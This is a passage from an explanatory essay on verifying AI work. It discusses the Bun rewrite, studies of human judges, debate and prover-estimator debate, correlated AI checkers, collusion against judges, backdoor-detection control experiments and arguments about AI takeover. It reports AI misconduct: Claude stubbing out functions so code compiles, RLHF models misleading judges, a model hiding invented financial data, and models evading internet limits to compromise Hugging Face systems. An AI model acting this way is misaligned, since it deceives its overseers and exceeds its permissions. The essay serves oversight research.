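Despite these problems, testing has supported some very large pieces of AI-written software. Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so his account is not independent.

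The project was unusually well suited to testing. The new program was supposed to do exactly what the old one did, so the old one both defined the correct behavior and provided results to check against. The old program's test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, and could run unchanged on the new version. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the new version passed the whole suite on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted, before he merged it into the main code.

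The tests mattered because easier checks had already proved unreliable. When Sumner asked Claude to make the code compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which would have let the code compile without doing its job. Sumner changed the instructions, had other copies of Claude review each change, and read a lot of the code himself.

After the new version had passed every test, people found 19 things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. The examples show what the tests had missed:

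- One instruction sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version that users receive. A feature for web developers worked in the programmers' own version and sometimes broke in the released one.
- Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used a larger one, such as 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.
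- Bun crashed when it read a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes, which the old version had handled.

Sumner says that all 19 have been fixed. He also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, so the old program had many faults too, despite its large test suite. After the merge, his team added a system that continually feeds unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read files and code. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

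The new version has also had a lot of real use, because Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison checked the copy on his own computer and reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside it (Willison, 2026). In mid-July, Bun still offered the new version only as a "canary", an early release for people willing to report problems.

So a thorough test suite can catch most of the mistakes in a huge piece of AI-written software, and real use can expose many of the rest. But this is weaker evidence about designs that nobody understands. Sumner's team knew the old program well, and he says anyone who understood it can understand the translation. A new grid controller, by contrast, has no older program whose behaviour it should copy.

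### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the ordinary work of 802 developers at a software company, covering 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed per month. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

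The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and so did later fixes. This is encouraging, because a large increase in bad code would probably have forced the company to undo more of it. The researchers could not randomly assign AI tools to developers, but that mostly affects their estimate of how much the tools increased output.

The revert rate can stay flat while the code gets worse, because developers revert only the faults they notice. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 40 are faulty, and its developers notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is 2%. With AI, the company makes 2,000 changes a month, of which 120 are faulty, but its busier developers notice and revert only a third of those. The revert rate is still 2%, but the faulty changes left in the code have risen from 20 a month to 80.

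These figures are invented, but people did review the real company's code less closely. He and colleagues found that the number of changes per reviewer had doubled and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people also reviewed changes to open-source AI projects less often when the changes showed signs of AI use, although the difference disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them. A reviewer can also wrongly believe that they understand a change, as Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, whereas someone who writes the code unaided has to understand it to make progress.

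Some faults also take time to appear. AI's share of the company's changes rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended. A security weakness could remain unnoticed for years. A misspelt button also counts the same in the revert rate as a leak of customer records.

### Conditions that made testing work

Bun's tests existed before the AI began, and Sumner made sure that they still ran. If Claude had written the tests along with the code, it could have made the same mistake in both, or written tests that its code was sure to pass. But independent tests were not enough in SpecBench, where the AI could still fit its programs to visible tests it had not written. Bun had far more tests, and reviewers could compare each new file with the old one, so a giant lookup table would have been easy to spot.

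Held-out cases are the main protection when no such comparison exists. They worked in SpecBench because they resembled real use more closely than the visible tests did. Many of the same bad programs would have passed additional tests of single features, even hidden ones. For Bun, early users in effect supplied the held-out cases, because their projects were of a size and kind that the test suite did not include.

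Using the public in this way is reasonable only when mistakes are easy to reverse. People who tried the early version of Bun could go back to the old one, and the software company could undo a bad change. Being able to reverse a mistake limits the harm from each false pass and gives developers a chance to add a test for it, but it does not reduce the number of false passes.

The grid engineers could meet the first two conditions by having a separate team write the tests and by keeping some records of storms and equipment failures on a computer the AI can't reach. Making failures easy to reverse is harder, because a transformer that burned out before they switched back to the old controller could take months to replace.

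## Whether people judge worse as AI improves, and whether AI can help them judge

Bun's developers could run the new program and compare its output with the old one's. A legal opinion, a research paper or an assessment of an AI's safety can't be checked that way, so someone has to read it and decide whether it is right. Researchers have measured how well people do this by asking them to judge AI answers to questions when only the researchers know the correct answers.

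### Training an AI to win approval

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained two small models in roughly this way and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training.

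In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Training for the programming task rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried reviewer.

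| Task and training signal | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before training | After | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. When the training signal came from ratings of similar answers, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Those programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted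 itself less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they repeated the training with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three settings, reading with general user preferences, and did not repeat the experiments with human judges. The training code for the programming task had a milder version of the same fault, cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions.

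The judges did make these mistakes, but the mistakes are weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the AI usually has the facts it needs. They are more relevant to tasks that are too hard for the AI and that its judges can't check. An AI given such a task can't answer correctly, but it can still learn to give answers that sound correct. The grid engineers may have given their AI such a task without knowing it.

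### Judging answers outside one's own field

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people judging ordinary AI systems that nobody had trained to fool them. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually right, and their accuracy rose to 71%. They would have scored 75% if they had simply accepted the answers the AI gave when asked directly.

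Each participant faced one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Of those 72, 40 had caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. In another 20 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Questioning an AI until it contradicts itself is a sensible strategy, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against an AI that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

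A follow-up experiment gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 similar questions. They saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI answers also scored 73%, and two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI made the others less accurate, but it didn't help them much.

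The freelancers each spent about 16 hours on research and, on average, did slightly worse than someone who accepted every AI answer would have. The research helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But it generally made them more confident in the AI, even when the AI was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. If an AI's answer makes five claims and four are true, a reader who confirms the four may feel surer of the conclusion, even though the error in the fifth undermines it.

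An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI answered hard questions better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger difference. This suggests that people often relied on their own knowledge when they could and accepted the AI's answer when they couldn't.

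That strategy can work well. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a doctor knows the answers to 20 of the 100, including 10 that the AI gets wrong. If she answers those 20 herself and copies the AI on the other 80, she scores 80 and beats the AI without evaluating any answer she didn't already know. Once a newer AI also gets those 20 right, her advantage disappears. The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, since people may also ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern was also absent from the reading questions, where the combination of person and AI had done better too.

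### Overseeing AI agents

Programmers now often supervise AI agents that carry out many steps on their own and return finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The researchers had the agent return correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a fault that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often overlooked the hidden faults while remaining highly confident. Some only ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

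People noticed faults mostly when a test had already found them, which is evidence against relying on human review to catch what tests miss. In a separate set of 12 interviews, some people said they checked an AI less once it had done good work for a while. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. A better AI makes fewer such mistakes, so its users get fewer reminders to check its work. But the study did not compare weaker and stronger agents, so it doesn't show that people oversee a better AI less well.

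Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also wears down the skills that oversight requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when it fails. The 2026 paper is a position paper with no new measurements, but randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin support part of its argument. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, programmers in those experiments who learned a new code library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it without AI, and were worse at reading code and finding bugs.

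The same paper argues that the volume of AI's output will overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. It reports that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code and that reviewers write fewer comments per line. But fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved. Neither the comment count nor the software company's flat rate of undone changes can show whether people are missing more faults.

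Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, discuss what happens when people build on work before checking it. They call the outstanding checks "verification debt" and observe that even a short AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to examine. They suggest keeping a map of which claims depend on which, so that researchers who discover an error can find everything it affects. Before an important decision, someone would have to complete the missing checks or take responsibility for going ahead without them. The paper is a commentary and doesn't test whether these proposals work.

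Comprehension audits are a stricter proposal for companies that develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop that research until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release products. Auditing only a sample would keep the cost modest, and the possibility of an audit would give people a reason to understand what they approve.

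The audits would test what the team understands, but a team can understand its work well and still be wrong. As an exception, people would not have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does beyond what experts in the field generally know. The grid engineers could therefore pass by explaining how they had trained and tested the controller, without being able to explain why it throws a particular switch. A stricter rule would exclude nearly all neural networks, but because of this exception, an audit can't show whether an unexplained design is good.

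### AI research that experts rejected

People can still easily recognise some bad AI work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers on AI. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's two papers, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in rejecting both.

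The agent did all the programming without human help, but its research judgement was much weaker. It tested its ideas on small datasets that it had invented or picked by hand, and it presented negative results as findings even though the experiments were too small to support them. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

This is good evidence that a polished paper doesn't automatically fool experts, but it covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the same questions, and nobody has that preparation for a problem that only the AI has solved. The papers were poor enough to reject easily, whereas the worrying case is a very good paper with one serious mistake.

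AI reviewers also did well in this study. The agent sent drafts to another AI agent and to outside AI reviewing tools over dozens of rounds. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviews would have been a useful warning to a person deciding whether to use the paper.

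### How a debate between two AIs works

Researchers in scalable oversight look for systematic ways to use AI to help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger AI. One of the best-known methods is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and each is rewarded only for winning.

Suppose the grid engineers want to know whether the controller will keep every line below its limit when any one line fails. They ask one AI to defend the controller and another to criticise it:

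1. The defender claims that no single failure will cause an overload, because the controller always has a spare route for the power.
2. The critic names an exception. If line 14 fails at 6 p.m. on a cold January day, line 9 will carry 112% of its limit.
3. The defender replies that the controller will split a substation, which brings line 9 down to 95%.
4. The critic answers that splitting the substation pushes line 11 up to 108%.
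5. An engineer simulates this one case and looks at line 11.

The original claim covered every line and thousands of patterns of demand, far more than the engineer could examine. The debate reduced it to one number she can check. The critic wins if line 11 is overloaded. Otherwise the defender wins, and the engineer has some reason to trust the controller, because a critic searching hard for an overload chose this case and was wrong.

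An honest debater should have an advantage because a false claim depends on at least one false step, and the honest debater has to expose only one. Irving and colleagues expected that refuting a lie would usually be easier than telling one successfully. A judge who can only check a certificate can settle questions in NP, such as whether a number has a small divisor. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who watches a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include claims that no input of a certain kind causes harm, for which a certificate may not exist.

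Real AIs don't play perfectly. If the controller fails only when two particular sensors give the same reading, and the critic misses this case, the defender will win honestly and the engineer will install a bad controller. Debate also can't correct the evidence that settles the final step, so if the simulator is wrong about line 11, the verdict will be wrong too.

### Arguments too long to check

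A debater may also know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the error in the argument for it. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments in which people played the debaters. Suppose the defender supports its claim with ten smaller claims, supports each of those with ten more, and continues for five levels. That makes 100,000 claims at the bottom. If one of them is false and neither AI knows which, the critic has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading the judge to it. The judge will almost always see only sound steps and side with the defender.

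The judge can't simply accept the critic's complaint that the argument is too long to trust, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long argument, even a correct one.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, not find a false one. The prover can then challenge one of these estimates, and the two repeat the process on that step.

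Suppose a conclusion needs 100 steps, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The argument doesn't establish the conclusion, even though the estimator has found no specific fault in it. To defend the argument, the prover must show that some of the estimates are too low, which is hard if it can't locate the false step either.

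This also makes the task harder for honest provers, whose arguments must be stable, meaning that small changes to the estimates hardly affect the conclusion. For example, an argument from three independent sources, each sufficient alone and each with a 10% chance of being wrong, is stable because the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under assumptions of this kind, an honest AI can win without much more computing power than its opponent. Their theorem is about idealised AIs and does not show how well actual models would debate. Some true claims may also have no stable argument. A long mathematical proof, for example, depends on every step, although Lean can check the steps.

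### Debate and criticism in experiments

Most experiments with human judges have given the debaters information that the judge lacks. The debaters can read a story, while the judge sees only the question and whatever the debaters quote from it. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues with AI debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

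Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. Judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Advocates of debate would hope for this pattern as AI improves. The result may depend on the set-up, however, because a judge can easily confirm a quotation from a story. Quotations may be much less helpful to an engineer who lacks the skill to follow an argument about power flows.

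The comparison with a single adviser also favored debate, because the adviser was wrong half the time and few people would use such an AI. A fairer comparison lets the adviser argue for whichever answer it prefers. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried this with weak AI judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage. Debate made the judges more accurate when the stronger AI preferred the wrong answer, and somewhat less accurate when it preferred the right one.

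Recchia and colleagues saw part of this pattern in people. In their first experiment, half of the 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the AI. These participants were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they did clearly better on the questions that the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the result needs to be confirmed in another experiment. If it is confirmed, debate would be most useful where a mistaken approval does much more damage than a mistaken rejection, as with the grid. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped people more than hearing a modern AI argue for its preferred answer.

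An AI can also help by listing faults for a person to check. At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written criticisms. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time for mistakes that occurred naturally in AI-written code. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked with it.

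Shiven Sinha and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result when they gave models incorrect programs and asked for an input that would make each one fail. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the best models at the time, found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs, although the researchers estimated that it could solve up to 48% of the same problems from scratch. Newer models may do much better. Still, finding a solution was easier for o3-mini than finding the fault in someone else's, the opposite of what Leike's principle would suggest.

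### When the gap widens

Debate and criticism need to work when the AI is far ahead of its judge. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works across such gaps. They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one side oversees the other, and fitted curves to the results. In one game, the overseer looks for a backdoor that the other AI has hidden in a program. They measured ability on the Elo scale, used in chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much.

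They also considered helping the overseer with a chain of AIs. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. With the best number of links, they estimated the following chances of success across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden enemy among the players) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
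| Wargames | 9.4% |

The overseer's chances of success fall further as the gap grows. These are projections from fitted curves, and success means something different in each game, so the exact figures don't carry over to a grid or a laboratory. But even under favourable assumptions, an overseer who succeeds half the time or less is a poor safeguard when a single failure would be disastrous.

Debate did best. Recchia and colleagues note that judges of debates did no worse when the debaters became more capable. Judges did better when they became more capable themselves, but the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. In practice, people would use a stronger AI for harder questions.

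Nobody has yet shown that AI assistance improves as fast as the gap between the AI's ability and that of its human judges grows. To show it, researchers would have to make the questions harder as the AI improved, and find that judges with AI help accepted no more wrong answers than before. There is no published evidence from practical use either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using these methods in production, though developers may do so without publishing it.

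### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Companies already use AI to check AI, mostly in simpler ways than debate. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports that the economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors call this a "tempting shortcut". They argue that two systems with the same assumptions will reinforce each other's errors and give people false confidence.

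Suppose an AI produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a second AI checks them and normally catches 90% of errors. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first AI's, it misses about five wrong answers. But suppose 30 of the 50 come from a mistake that both AIs make. The checker approves all 30 and misses two of the other 20, so 32 wrong answers get through. A company using the checker would see it reject 18 wrong answers and might conclude that it was working well.

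AI models share many mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Buying a checker from another company may therefore help less than expected, and may help even less as both companies' models improve.

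An AI checker can be useful even if it shares some mistakes with the AI whose work it checks. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the faults in papers that an AI had written. People looking for faults may notice things they missed while writing, and the same seems true of AI. Engineers can also give the checker different evidence. If one AI designs the grid controller in a simulator and another checks it against records of real storms, they are less likely to be wrong about the same thing. People also make different mistakes from AI, which is a reason to keep some human reviewers even if they are less accurate on average.

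### AIs that cooperate against the judge

A critic might also keep quiet about a flaw deliberately, rather than by honest mistake. The defender and the critic might both want the judge to approve a bad design, for example because they are copies of one AI with a hidden goal. The critic could then raise only a few harmless objections, so that it appears to try but loses the argument.

Advocates of debate reply that the two AIs can't both gain a higher reward by agreeing to hide a fault, because one wins only if the other loses. This argument is persuasive for AIs that care only about winning. It does not apply to AIs that care more about something outside the debate, which are the ones that worry people who expect scheming. Developers can make cooperation harder by using unrelated models and preventing them from communicating privately.

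The grid engineers could use planted faults to check their critic as well as their tests. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere ran experiments in 2023 in which one copy of GPT-4 looked for backdoors in code that another copy had written. They mixed in programs with backdoors they already knew about. If the checking copy failed to report those, they would know it was either incompetent or cooperating with the other copy, and could stop relying on it in either case. The method works only while the critic can't tell a planted fault from one its partner left on purpose, and a more capable AI will probably be better at telling them apart.

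## Solutions that cannot be tried safely before they are used

Engineers who still doubt a grid controller after simulation and debate can install it in one district and watch what happens. They can't test a solution this way if the conditions that matter arise only in full use. If a failure in full use also can't be undone, they would discover the mistake too late to correct it.

### A coolant that passed its trials

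Early household refrigerators contained gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could leak and poison people. Around 1930, the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement. Midgley demonstrated one to other chemists by inhaling it and blowing out a candle, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. It also reacted with almost nothing, so it lasted for years inside a refrigerator.

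The same stability made CFCs harmful in a way that no trial of a refrigerator could have revealed. They last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the consequences in 1974. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then pulls that atom away from the chlorine, which can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

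In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, and they eventually ended nearly all of it. They still had time because the damage had grown gradually. Chemical companies could sell substitutes. The ozone layer can recover as the chlorine from CFCs declines, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone.

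Recovery is slow, however. One common CFC stays in the air for about 100 years on average, so roughly 60% of it remains 50 years after emissions stop. In a 2022 assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. As with rofecoxib, people discovered the harm late but could still stop adding to it.

### The first critical try

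People might not get that chance with an AI powerful enough to stop them from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that anyone who builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will face this problem. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides the work into two periods. Before, no AI can kill everyone or resist correction, so researchers can safely test their methods for aligning AI. After, an AI can do these things, and the methods have to work even though researchers could test them only Before.

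The supplement compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could fool a weak AI into thinking it has a chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this differs from one capable enough to recognise a real chance. To predict from an AI's internal workings what it would do with more power, researchers would need a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not have tested that theory in the conditions that matter. Having several superintelligences police each other has the same problem, because it would also have to work the first time.

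Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers who have a strong theory of what they are building sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes. They think AI researchers have no comparable theory. They also argue that even a very successful theory can fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light despite being extremely accurate at ordinary speeds. They imagine aliens who will reward humanity for making an interstellar delivery but destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's theory would have a great deal of evidence that they were ready. One of the few warnings would be a small discrepancy between the theory and Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century.

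Newton's theory gives the kinetic energy of a payload of mass m travelling at speed v as ½mv². The correct figure is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), so the error would be the difference between the two.

| Speed as a share of the speed of light | How far Newton's figure falls short |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (the Earth's speed round the Sun) | Less than one part in 100 million |
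| 10% | 0.75% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 69% |

Scientists who could send only one payload, at 90% of the speed of light, would provide less than a third of the energy it needs. But if they could first send payloads at 10% and 50%, they would see the error growing and know the theory was flawed. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if there are no useful intermediate tests. They could reply that Bob differs from a payload because someone who plans to abuse power has a reason to behave perfectly until he can get away with it.

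### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models that misbehave in the ways they fear, and study what fixes them. They can also set standards for how well they should understand an AI's internal workings, and check whether they meet those standards.

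He also doubts that an alignment method would have to keep working through one large jump in ability. Developers can keep training and correcting an AI as it gradually becomes more capable. They can study deception in particular while AI is still weak, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, which they might otherwise never notice.

Christiano is less optimistic that developers will do this. He expects that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also thinks an AI takeover could be abrupt. In his view, the need to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

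### Evidence that would separate the two views

A run of successful tests on weak AI would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the tests to succeed. If each side gives a method a 90% chance of passing its next test, a pass doesn't favour either side.

They differ more about how methods will fail. If Christiano is right, dangerous behaviour should usually appear first in a mild form, and researchers should be able to predict from one generation of AI how well a method will work on the next. They could publish these predictions before developers train each new model, and count how many come true. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, some methods should fail suddenly when an AI gains a new ability, even after many accurate predictions. In that case, researchers should also find AIs that behave well when they recognise a test but misbehave when they think they have a real opportunity.

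OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which a limited number of OpenAI employees used internally. It failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in use. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the earlier tests to miss these failures, and Christiano would expect people to notice them and be able to correct them.

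Mild forms of deception have also appeared early. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI didn't say how often such behavior occurs. Trials can also cause harm. In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around limits on their internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

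More evidence of this kind could show whether early warnings are common, but not that one would come before the last and most dangerous failure, because no AI tested so far has had a realistic chance of taking over.

### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith wants to use AI to do alignment research, starting with the parts that people can check. His goal in *Can we safely automate alignment research* is an AI that can safely do this research as well as the best human experts. People could then use it to work on more capable systems without immediately trusting it to work alone.

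Some alignment research is easy to evaluate because people only have to see whether a score went up. Much of the rest is experimental work, which Carlsmith likens to normal science. He calls what remains "conceptual" research. Neither experiments nor formal methods help much with it, so people can only judge its arguments by thinking about them. Examples include analyses of threats that nobody can study yet and the overall argument that a new AI is safe to use. Einstein's relativity would not count as conceptual in this sense, because astronomers could check its predictions about Mercury.

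Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check, then using it to learn how to judge the rest. For instance, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure how many of the errors people catch with AI help. They could ask an AI to forecast the future of a simulated society, then run the simulation to check the forecast. They could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it will do on problems they can't check. These methods depend on the AI not deliberately distorting the results, so Carlsmith gives a high priority to detecting scheming.

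An obvious objection is that the part testing can't settle is the part that matters. The final judgement that an untested AI is safe can't rest on test results alone, and Bowkis and colleagues think people could get it badly wrong even without sabotage. Carlsmith answers that engineers make similar judgements about rockets and nuclear plants by extending a detailed understanding of what they have already tested. This is a fair answer if automated research produces such an understanding of AI. Rocket engineers can rely on well-tested physics, but nobody yet has an equally reliable theory of how an AI's goals change as it becomes more capable.

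One critic also doubts that experiments can do so much without good conceptual work. He found that some sources give about 1 millisecond for the time brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, while others give 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. He thinks the shorter one is actually the time the chemical takes to drift away, and that people could discover this error only by questioning what the experiment measured. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests this explanation, people can probably test it. The critic answered that the test would not show whether the AI had missed other flaws.

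### A study of automated alignment researchers

The checkable part of the plan has had some early success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other AI models. Two of the three authors work at or with Anthropic, whose models they used. The study covered ten failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, seeking power, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

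For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. They had up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. Three to five benchmarks measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For example, a method that raised the score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap.

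The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards progress on every benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of only

√(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%.

A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

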